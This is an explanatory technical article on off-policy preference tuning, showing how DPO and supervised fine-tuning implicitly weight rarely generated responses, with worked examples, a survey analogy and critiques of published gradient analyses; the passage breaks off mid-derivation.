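# Extreme Weights from Rarely Generated Responses in Off-Policy Preference Learning

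## What is preference tuning, and when is its data off-policy?

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give the better response and less likely to give the worse one. This stage usually follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers until it replies to questions instead of continuing them. Preference tuning is used for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as style and the finer points of what people like in an answer.

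The two responses in a comparison sometimes come from the model being trained. Often they come from another model or a person, and they may be responses that the model being trained would almost never produce. This changes how strongly each response affects training.

### The model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions for reward, uses the word *policy* for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and work on preference tuning has taken the word over. Here the action is a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, given $x$, writes exactly $y$. Since the model writes one token at a time, this is a product:

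$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Such products shrink quickly. If a model gives a 200-token response a fairly high average (geometric mean) probability of 0.8 per token, the whole response has probability $0.8^{200}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Another response of the same length, worded slightly less like the model's own writing, might average 0.7 per token. Its probability is about $10^{-31}$, roughly 400 billion times smaller. Any particular long response is therefore improbable, even one the model does write, so "rarely generated" is only meaningful relative to other responses of similar length. In practice, people usually compute with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The two responses have log-probabilities of about −45 and −71.

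### From comparisons to the DPO loss

A preference dataset consists of triples: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). To learn from them one needs some account of how quality turns into choices, and the usual account is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the judge prefers one response to another with a probability that depends only on the gap between their scores:

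$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

The older way of using this model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One first fits a separate network, the reward model, to the comparisons, and then trains the policy to earn high reward without straying too far from where it started:

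$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The average runs over prompts as well, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

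The KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the reference is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it grows as $\pi$ comes to favour responses that the reference seldom gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference and a small one leaves it freer to increase reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, pursues the same objective without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution,

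$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

That is, the best policy takes the reference and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

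$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of each observed preference in terms of policies alone. DPO puts the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. Write $\Delta$ for how much further the policy has moved toward the chosen response than toward the rejected one, relative to the reference:

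$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is then the average of $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$ over the responses in the dataset, whereas the RLHF objective averages over responses that $\pi$ generates. Computing the DPO loss therefore doesn't require generating any text from the model.

How a pair acts on the model depends on the gradient of this loss, the vector that says how the loss changes as one nudges each of the network's parameters. The reference is frozen and contributes nothing to it, so for one pair

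$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Each $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Training steps against the gradient, which has a minus sign in front, so the update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ scales the update. It lies between 0 and $\beta$, and is large when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the coefficient is 0.088 for a pair at $\Delta = -20$ and 0.012 for a pair at $\Delta = 20$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this coefficient could make the model degenerate.

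At the first step of training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every $\Delta$ is zero and every pair gets the coefficient $\beta/2$, however likely the model is to generate its responses. Later the coefficient changes, but it depends only on the ratio of the responses' probabilities under the policy to those under the reference, not on their absolute probability.

### Whose responses are they?

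Preference tuning with DPO involves up to three distributions. The current policy $\pi$ is the model at the current training step. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model in the DPO loss. The behaviour policy $\mu$ is whatever produced the responses in the dataset, and it is easy to forget because it does not appear in the loss.

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the behaviour policy and the reference are the same model. One samples pairs of responses from the reference model, has people label them, and trains on the result. They add that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets than collect new labels. If the model that generated such a dataset is available, it can serve as the reference. If not, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference, which narrows the gap between $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ without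 closing it.

In the strict sense, which is the one that matters for the mathematics, data is *on-policy* if it comes from the current policy and *off-policy* if it comes from anything else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that people who work on preference tuning also use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the same edition of the model, such as the checkpoint from just before preference tuning began. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses "on-policy DPO" for methods that sample from intermediate versions of the model during training, which is closer to the strict sense.

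*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a method aimed at hallucination, uses a still looser definition, under which a response counts as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small constant $\epsilon$. The test is whether the model *could* plausibly have written the response, regardless of who did. This is reasonable, but a fixed $\epsilon$ is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, since a model's own 200-token answer may have a probability of $10^{-20}$. The paper also argues that DPO's gradient vanishes on responses the reference almost never gives. In that argument, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ shrinks toward zero while $\pi$ stays fixed, but in DPO the two start out equal, so the coefficient starts at $\beta/2$.

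Data can also be on-policy when training begins and become off-policy soon after. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, had its fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, scored the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst. It then ran DPO on the roughly 21,000 pairs left after filtering, with the same fine-tuned model as the frozen reference. At the first step, the behaviour, reference and current policies are all the same model, though picking the best and worst attempts already makes the pairs unlike a plain sample of its output. The data becomes off-policy after the first update, which changes $\pi$ but not the dataset.

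Even a small drift can make the data off-policy. If training lowers the average token probability of a stored 200-token response from 0.80 to 0.79, the response becomes about twelve times less likely than when the model wrote it. Such drops are common because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Lambert describes runs in which the probability of the chosen response also falls, but more slowly than that of the rejected one.

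The same problem is milder in online reinforcement learning than in DPO on a fixed dataset, which never refreshes its responses. Large online systems generate responses on one set of machines and update the model on another, so the responses usually come from a slightly older version of the model. Lambert regards exact synchronization as impossible, and designers of these systems bet that nearly on-policy data is good enough.

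Much preference data is off-policy from the start. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized model from another company, and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. They relied on the Delta Learning hypothesis, which is that the contrast between the responses in a pair matters more than which model wrote them. A year earlier, the developers of Tülu 3 had concluded that some of the responses should come from the model being trained. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, presents both practices as viable.

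### Samples from the wrong distribution

Statisticians faced the underlying problem long before language models. Suppose a town has 500 renters and 500 homeowners, and the council wants to know how many residents support a new bus line. 80% of renters and 40% of owners support it, so the true figure is 60%. The council sends everyone a questionnaire, which owners return with probability 0.5 and renters with probability 0.1. About 250 owners reply, 100 of them in favour, and about 50 renters reply, 40 of them in favour. The plain average of the replies is 140 out of 300, or 47%.

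*Inverse probability weighting* (IPW) corrects this by weighting each form by one over its probability of being returned. An owner's form counts for 2 people and a renter's for 10. The weighted number in favour is $100 \times 2 + 40 \times 10 = 600$ out of 1,000 residents, which is the right answer. The method requires that, within each group, the people who reply resemble those who don't, and that every group has some chance of replying. The second condition is called *positivity*, or overlap, and is needed because no weight can recover the opinion of people who never answer.

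Medical researchers use the same method to compare treatments when doctors chose who received them, rather than assigning them at random. The relevant probability is a patient's chance of receiving the treatment, and positivity requires that every patient could have ended up in either group. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that when some of these chances are close to zero, a few patients receive extreme weights and have an outsized influence on the result.

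*Importance sampling* is the same identity written for two distributions. Suppose one wants the average of some quantity $f(y)$ over responses from $\pi$ but has only responses from $\mu$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, f(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y)\right]$$

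provided $\mu$ gives some probability to everything that $\pi$ does. The ratio $\pi/\mu$ is the correcting weight. In the survey, renters are half of the town but a sixth of the forms, so their weight is $\tfrac12 \div \tfrac16 = 3$. Owners are half of the town and five sixths of the forms, and their weight is 0.6. The proportion is five to one, as it was with 10 and 2. Off-policy preference training ordinarily applies no such weight, and relative to on-policy training this has the effect of multiplying each response by the reciprocal, $\mu/\pi$.

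The *bias* of an estimate made from a sample is the difference between its average value over many repetitions of the sampling and the true value. Its *variance* is the average squared distance between a single estimate and that average, which measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

The council's plain average has a bias of about −13 percentage points, and surveying a town ten times the size would not reduce it. The weighted average has no bias, but it depends heavily on 50 renters. If one of them changes their mind, the weighted average moves by a full percentage point, while any one form moves the plain average by a third of a point. Training involves the same choice between errors, because the gradient from one batch of pairs is also an estimate. It can point in the wrong direction on average,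 or it can be right on average but vary widely from batch to batch.

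## How does training on rare responses amount to inverse probability weighting?

Importance sampling rewrites an average over the policy's responses as an average over the data, and the same algebra works in the other direction. Let $g(y)$ be any quantity that depends on a response, such as the gradient that the response contributes to training. Write out its average over the data, multiply and divide each term by $\pi(y)$, and read the result as an average over the policy's own samples:

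$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[g(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,g(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}\,g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}\,g(y)\right]$$

Inverse probability weighting requires the policy to give some probability to every response the data can contain. Language models meet this condition because the softmax function turns the network's score for each token (its *logit*) into a probability that is never exactly zero.

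So training on data from $\mu$ has the same average gradient as sampling responses from the policy and multiplying each one's gradient by $\mu/\pi$, the *implicit weight*. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with these probabilities:

| Response | Policy $\pi$ | Data $\mu$ | Implicit weight $\mu/\pi$ | Correcting weight $\pi/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 9 |
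| B | 0.0999 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.0002 |

On average, 10,000 samples from the policy contain 9,000 As, 999 Bs and one C, while a dataset of 10,000 responses has about 1,000 As, 4,000 Bs and 5,000 Cs. To reproduce the dataset's total gradient from the policy's samples, one would have to count the single C 5,000 times, each B four times and each A about a ninth of a time. The implicit weights always average 1 over the policy's samples, since $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\mu(y)/\pi(y) = \sum_y \mu(y) = 1$, so a very large weight on one response leaves less weight for the others.

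### Supervised fine-tuning on one answer

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example answers, so its gradient is the average of $-\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the data. Putting this in the place of $g$ gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, state the result in this general form and then specialize it. A typical dataset has one answer $y^*$ per prompt. If one treats that answer as the only one the data could have contained, $\mu(y^*)=1$, and the implicit weight is $1/\pi(y^*)$ for the answer and zero for everything else:

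$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the sample matches the answer exactly and 0 otherwise. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, use this form to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which averages $r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the policy's samples. Supervised fine-tuning then looks like reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the answer word for word, times an extra factor of $1/\pi$. They call this view a "theoretical lens", since the training program still computes the ordinary loss on the stored answer.

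The factor $1/\pi(y)$ has to stay fixed during differentiation. If $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]/\pi(y)$ were treated as a reward that changes with the policy, every policy would earn the same average reward, $\pi(y^*)\times 1/\pi(y^*) = 1$. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the identity equates two gradients at the current policy, and that neither is the derivative of an expected reward containing this ratio.

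The single-answer form can also make on-policy data look off-policy. Suppose the policy writes a 200-token answer to which it gives probability $4\times10^{-20}$, and is immediately trained on it. The factor $1/\pi$ is about $2\times10^{19}$, even though the answer is on-policy. Averaging over the answers that could have entered the dataset resolves the contradiction. An answer $y$ enters with probability $\mu(y)$ and then gets the factor $1/\pi(y)$, so its average weight is $\mu(y)/\pi(y)$, which is 1 here because the policy generated the data and $\mu=\pi$. A large $1/\pi$ is therefore no evidence that a response is off-policy unless one also knows how likely the source of the data was to write it.

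One can also apply the identity token by token, as Li and colleagues do. A token with probability 0.8 gets a factor of 1.25, and multiplying 200 such factors gives the $2\times10^{19}$ above. The token version has smaller weights because it replaces only the choice of the next token with the policy's own, while the text before that token still comes from the dataset.

Without the weights, supervised fine-tuning would have no effect on average. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own samples is zero, because $\sum_y \pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y\nabla\pi(y)$ and the probabilities always sum to 1. For the same reason, subtracting 1 from every implicit weight doesn't change the average gradient. In the example this leaves −0.89 for A, 3 for B and 4,999 for C, so training pushes A down and the other two up. The supervised signal comes entirely from the weights, and there is no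 useful on-policy signal underneath for them to distort.

The average update is much less extreme than the weight. If each of the three responses has its own adjustable logit, the average update is proportional to $\mu-\pi$, which is −0.8 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C. C's weight of 5,000 contributes only 0.5 on average because the policy would generate C once in 10,000 samples. Li and colleagues make this point for the single-answer case, where the sampling probability cancels the factor $1/\pi$.

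### Pairs of responses

For DPO, suppose someone draws both responses independently from $\mu$ and then asks a judge which is better. The probability of getting a pair in which $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one is

$$2\,\mu(y_w)\,\mu(y_l)\,P(y_w\succ y_l)$$

with the 2 because the responses can come up in either order. Had the policy written both, the probability would be the same expression with $\pi$ in the place of $\mu$. Dividing one by the other removes the 2 and the label probability, and leaves a product of two ratios:

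$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs from }\mu}\big[g(y_w,y_l)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs from }\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)}\cdot\frac{\mu(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)}\;g(y_w,y_l)\right]$$

Here $g$ is the DPO gradient for one pair. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) derives the reciprocal of this weight by the same cancellation, first for reward models and then for DPO.

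In the three-response example, pairs of B and C make up 40% of the dataset. The policy would produce such a pair about twice in 100,000 attempts, so its implicit weight is about 20,000. A pair of A and C has a weight of about 560, and a pair of A and B has 0.44. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the same imbalance, noting that DPO counts every stored pair equally, whereas sampling from the policy would yield each pair at a rate proportional to $\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)$.

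The label probability cancels only if the judge applies the same standard whoever wrote the responses. This corresponds to the requirement in the survey that, within each group, the people who reply resemble those who don't. The cancellation also depends on labelling a pair after drawing it. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 decided beforehand that the stronger model's response would be the chosen one. Pan and colleagues analyse a version of this case, in which the chosen response comes from one distribution, here called $\mu_w$, and the rejected response independently from another, $\mu_l$. No judge is involved in making the data, so the label probability stays in the denominator and the implicit weight becomes

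$$\frac{\mu_w(y_w)\,\mu_l(y_l)}{2\,\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)\,P(y_w\succ y_l)}$$

The extra factor $1/(2P)$ is about 0.53 if a judge would agree with the assigned order 95% of the time, and 5 if a judge would agree only 10% of the time. Mislabelled pairs therefore get more weight than in on-policy training, because a judge would seldom have ordered them that way. Other ways of building pairs also break the independence. *OffSeeker* paired the best attempts at a task with the worst, so weighting these pairs would require the joint probability of the whole pair, not the product of separate probabilities.

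### Undoing the implicit weight

The importance sampling weight, $\pi/\mu$, is the reciprocal of the implicit weight, so weighting each response by it cancels the implicit weight and recovers the on-policy average. In the example, the 1,000 As at a weight of 9 count for 9,000, the 4,000 Bs at about 0.25 count for 999, and the 5,000 Cs at 0.0002 count for 1. Drawing 10,000 samples from the policy would give the same counts on average.

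The correcting weight is large for responses that the model generates often but the data seldom contain. In the example this is A, the response the model generates most often. C has the extreme implicit weight, but it has little effect after the correction. The two weights are easy to confuse because both are ratios of the same two probabilities and people call both of them importance weights. A response that the model rarely generates has a huge correcting weight only if the data contain it even more rarely.

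Ackermann and colleagues apply the correction to the reward model in RLHF, which ordinarily learns only from the starting model's pairs. As the policy moves away from that model, they periodically retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each by the product of the two correcting ratios, so that it fits the pairs the current policy would write. This retraining needs no new responses or labels. The method requires positivity, which holds if the data came from a language model with softmax outputs. Positivity can fail if the sampling procedure excluded unlikely tokens or if someone discarded certain kinds of response. The method also requires computing $\mu$, which nobody can do for answers written by people.

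Some methods therefore leave $\mu$ out. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which rewrites training answers to bring them closer to the model's own distribution, defines a correcting weight for each token and then sets the denominator to about 1, leaving only $\pi$. Wu and colleagues multiply the loss by the same factor in Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which improved results on mathematics but worsened them on factual questions. Zhou and colleagues apply the factor, rescaled for length, to DPO pairs. If each prompt has only one possible answer, $\mu$ is 1 and omitting it changes nothing. Otherwise the correction is incomplete. In the example, multiplying the data shares by $\pi$ and rescaling them gives 69% A, 31% B and 0.04% C, whereas the policy has 90%, 10% and 0.01%. Ackermann and colleagues raise this objection to the DPO version and note that multiplying by $\pi$ alone would be right only if the behaviour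 policy had given every response the same probability.

### The slope of the logarithm

Another factor of $1/\pi$ appears in analyses of DPO, and it has nothing to do with where the data came from. The derivative of $\log\pi$ with respect to $\pi$ is $1/\pi$, so

$$\nabla\log\pi(y) = \frac{1}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\pi(y)$$

For response C this slope is 10,000. It would still be 10,000 if the data were perfectly on-policy and C had an implicit weight of 1. The slope alone doesn't make the update large, because the other factor, $\nabla\pi$, is small in the same proportion. Raising C's logit by a small $\delta$ raises its probability by $\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta$, or about $0.0001\,\delta$. Multiplying that by the slope gives a change of just under $\delta$ in the log-probability.

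Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to two probability ratios, $x_1 = \pi(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)$ and $x_2 = \pi(y_l)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, and get

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{1}{x_1}\cdot\frac{\beta x_2^\beta}{x_1^\beta+x_2^\beta}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{1}{x_2}\cdot\frac{\beta x_2^\beta}{x_1^\beta+x_2^\beta}$$

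As training makes the rejected response less likely, $x_2$ shrinks and the slope of the loss with respect to $x_2$ grows. They conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. With $\beta=0.1$, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.001$, the slopes are −0.033 and 33, a thousandfold difference in size. Differentiating with respect to $\log x_1$ and $\log x_2$ instead removes the factors $1/x_1$ and $1/x_2$, giving slopes of −0.033 and 0.033. Their shared magnitude is the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ from the DPO gradient. The asymmetry therefore comes from measuring in probabilities instead of log-probabilities. Rejected responses may still fall faster for some other reason, but these slopes don't establish it.

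*InfoPO* (2025) infers from the slope that the gradient norm becomes extremely large as $\pi(y_l)$ approaches zero. This doesn't follow, for the reason just given. *3D-Properties* (2024) also finds that the slope for an unlikely rejected response is extremely large, but it applies the chain rule down to individual tokens and finds that the gradients from the chosen and rejected responses are on the same scale at that level.

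Part of the confusion probably comes from supervised fine-tuning on a single answer, where the implicit weight and the slope are both $1/\pi$. The implicit weight multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ in an average over the policy's samples, while the slope multiplies $\nabla\pi$ in the gradient for a given answer. Gan and colleagues mix the two. They define a loss whose main term is $C\log\pi$, where $C$ is a coefficient held fixed during differentiation, and give its gradient as $(C/\pi)\,\nabla\log\pi$. The correct gradient is $C\,\nabla\log\pi$, or equivalently $(C/\pi)\,\nabla\pi$. Automatic differentiation of the loss would avoid this error, but the formula makes the gradients for rare tokens look far larger than they are.

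### Where the analogy stops

The two averages in the identity are equal, but their estimates can vary by different amounts. An IPW estimator would sample responses from the policy and weight them, so it would draw C about once in 10,000 responses and count it 5,000 times. Off-policy training draws responses directly from $\mu$ and doesn't apply these weights.

Suppose one wants to estimate C's share of the data, which is 0.5, from 10,000 draws. Drawing from the data gives a standard error of 0.005. Drawing from the policy and applying the implicit weights is also right on average, but the standard error is 0.5, so the variance is about 10,000 times as large. In 37% of attempts, the policy would generate no C and the estimate would be zero.

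Gan and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as a form of reinforcement learning with high variance, in which the model learns only when a sample exactly matches the demonstration. This fairly describes the imaginary procedure, but actual fine-tuning trains directly on the demonstration in every pass. Wu and colleagues similarly infer from the factor $1/\pi$ that gradients become disproportionately large and training unstable. Fine-tuning may well be unstable on unfamiliar answers, but one would have to show this from the gradients that training computes, not from the identity alone.

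In the survey of renters and homeowners, off-policy training corresponds to the council's plain average. Relative to a representative sample, that average implicitly weights owners by 1.67 and renters by 0.33. The council used inverse probability weighting only for its other estimate.

So what statisticians know about the bias of the plain average applies here too, as long as the goal is to estimate the on-policy average. Ackermann and colleagues show the equivalent for reward models. If no setting of a reward model's parameters reproduces the human judge exactly, training it on the starting model's pairs will generally not produce the best fit for a later policy, even with unlimited data.

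The positivity assumption also carries over, and it limits what correction can do. A softmax model formally satisfies it because it gives every response nonzero probability, but a response with probability $10^{-31}$ under $\mu$ will not appear in any dataset.

The theory of variance applies once someone multiplies by $\pi/\mu$. For the corrected reward model, Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

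$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W\,C_l\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $C_l$ is the largest possible loss on one of them, $W$ is the largest correcting weight and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is. Their bound for unweighted training on the original distribution is the same without the $W$. Since this is an upper limit, the actual error need not grow in proportion to the largest weight, but the guarantee weakens in that proportion.

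The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it depends heavily on which ratio is used as the weight. With the correcting weights, the 10,000 responses in the example are worth about 1,230 samples from the policy. With the implicit weights, 10,000 samples from the policy would be worth about 4 responses from the data. Only the first figure describes something a person might do, which is to reweight the data to stand in for samples from the policy.

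The implicit weight can't be truncated directly, because ordinary training contains no explicit weight to cap. It can only be counteracted by multiplying the loss by another factor. Gan and colleagues multiply the loss of each token whose probability is below a threshold $\tau$ by that probability, and describe the scheme as similar to clipping. In terms of the single-answer identity, the weight becomes 1 below the threshold and remains $1/\pi$ above it. With $\tau=0.1$, a token of probability 0.10 has a weight of 10 and a token of probability 0.09 has a weight of 1, whereas a true cap at 10 would give both a weight of 10. In IPW, truncation adds some bias to reduce the variance of an estimate of a fixed quantity. Here there may be no excess variance to remove, and the added factor changes the average gradient that training follows.

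## Does the weighting change what the model finally learns?

Whether off-policy training is biased depends on the comparison, and two are common. The first is between the average gradients of off-policy and on-policy data at the current policy, which generally differ because the implicit weights differ from 1. The second is between the final model and the intended one, which for DPO is the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective under the judge's true rewards.

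A biased gradient does not always lead to a biased end point. For example, when points lie exactly on a straight line, entering some of them fifty times changes the steps a line-fitting algorithm takes, but it still ends on the same line.

### Why the source of the pairs can drop out

DPO behaves like this when the data is unlimited, every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in it (full support), the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy is *tabular*, meaning that training can set the probability of each response separately.

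Take any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ be the true probability that the judge prefers $y_1$, and let $q = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$ be the probability that the policy implies, with $\Delta$ computed as if $y_1$ were the chosen response. The average DPO loss over many labels of this pair is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. The total loss adds up these terms, each multiplied by the pair's share of the data. Minimizing a sum usually means trading its terms off against one another, and then the shares matter. Here there is nothing to trade off, because the policy $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ has $\beta\Delta = r_1 - r_2$ for every pair and so minimizes every term at once. Changing the shares doesn't move the minimum. With full support no other policy does as well, since the pairs fix the ratio between any two probabilities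 and the probabilities must sum to 1.

In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, $\beta$ is 1 and the starting policy is the reference. The minimizer gives A a probability of 76.8%, B 23.2% and C 0.06%. C makes up half of the responses in the dataset, has the highest reward and starts with an implicit weight of 5,000. But it ends up only about six times as likely as before, the same increase as with unlimited on-policy data.

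*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a matching theorem for a related loss, which compares $\pi(y_w)^\alpha$ with $\pi(y_l)^\alpha$ and leaves out the reference. Under the same conditions, this loss has only one minimizer, which gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, whatever distribution the pairs come from. A second theorem shows that the minimizer stays the same when each pair's loss is multiplied by a positive weight, which may depend on the current policy but not on which response the judge chose. The implicit weight of a pair and its reciprocal both meet these conditions, since each is a product of one ratio per response.

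The proof follows the distance between the current probabilities and the target probabilities as training proceeds. Each pair contributes to the rate of change of the squared distance a term of the form

$$-c\,(a^\alpha - b^\alpha)(a - b), \qquad a = \pi(y_2)\,\pi^*(y_1), \quad b = \pi(y_1)\,\pi^*(y_2)$$

where $\pi^*$ is now the target of this loss and $c$ is a positive number that contains the pair's frequency and weight. The two brackets always have the same sign, so no pair ever increases the distance. The weights affect only $c$, and with it the speed and route of training. The argument also covers DPO, where the reference probabilities rescale both terms of the first bracket equally and leave its sign alone.

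The requirement about the judge's choice excludes datasets like those for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, in which the source of a response decides whether it is the chosen one. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$, then among pairs that contain $y_1$ and $y_2$, the share in which $y_1$ is the chosen response is

$$\frac{\mu_w(y_1)\mu_l(y_2)}{\mu_w(y_1)\mu_l(y_2)+\mu_w(y_2)\mu_l(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mu_w(y_1)}{\mu_l(y_1)} - \log\frac{\mu_w(y_2)}{\mu_l(y_2)}\right)$$

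This is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is $\log(\mu_w/\mu_l)$. With full support, DPO's minimizer is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\mu_w/\mu_l)^{1/\beta}$, so what DPO learns depends on the choice of $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$.

### What happens when the conditions fail

With finite data, the shares determine how precisely training can estimate each comparison. In 10,000 pairs from the example's dataset, about 800 compare A with B, 1,000 compare A with C and 4,000 compare B with C. (The rest pair a response with itself.) On-policy sampling would give about 1,800 comparisons of A with B, two of A with C and probably none of B with C. The off-policy data is much better for learning how good C is, but somewhat worse for choosing between A and B, the two responses the model usually gives.

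Finite data also changes the minimizer itself. Many datasets have only two responses and one label per prompt. The observed preference rate is then 100%, even if the judge would choose the same response only 80% of the time, so the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows without limit. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that DPO's minimizers then do not depend on the reference policy, however large $\beta$ is. They attribute the reference policy's influence in practice to implicit constraints such as early stopping.

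A limited model makes the weights matter even with unlimited data. Consider a policy with one adjustable parameter $\theta$, which multiplies the reference probability of every long response by $\exp(\theta/\beta)$ and then rescales. For any pair of a long and a short response, this policy implies that the judge prefers the long one with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. Suppose the data contains two comparisons that conflict:

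- between two everyday responses, the judge prefers the long one 80% of the time;
- between two responses that the policy rarely gives, the judge prefers the long one 20% of the time.

If the everyday comparison makes up a share $w$ of the data, the slope of the loss is zero where

$$w\,\big(\sigma(\theta) - 0.8\big) + (1-w)\,\big(\sigma(\theta) - 0.2\big) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma(\theta) = 0.2 + 0.6\,w$$

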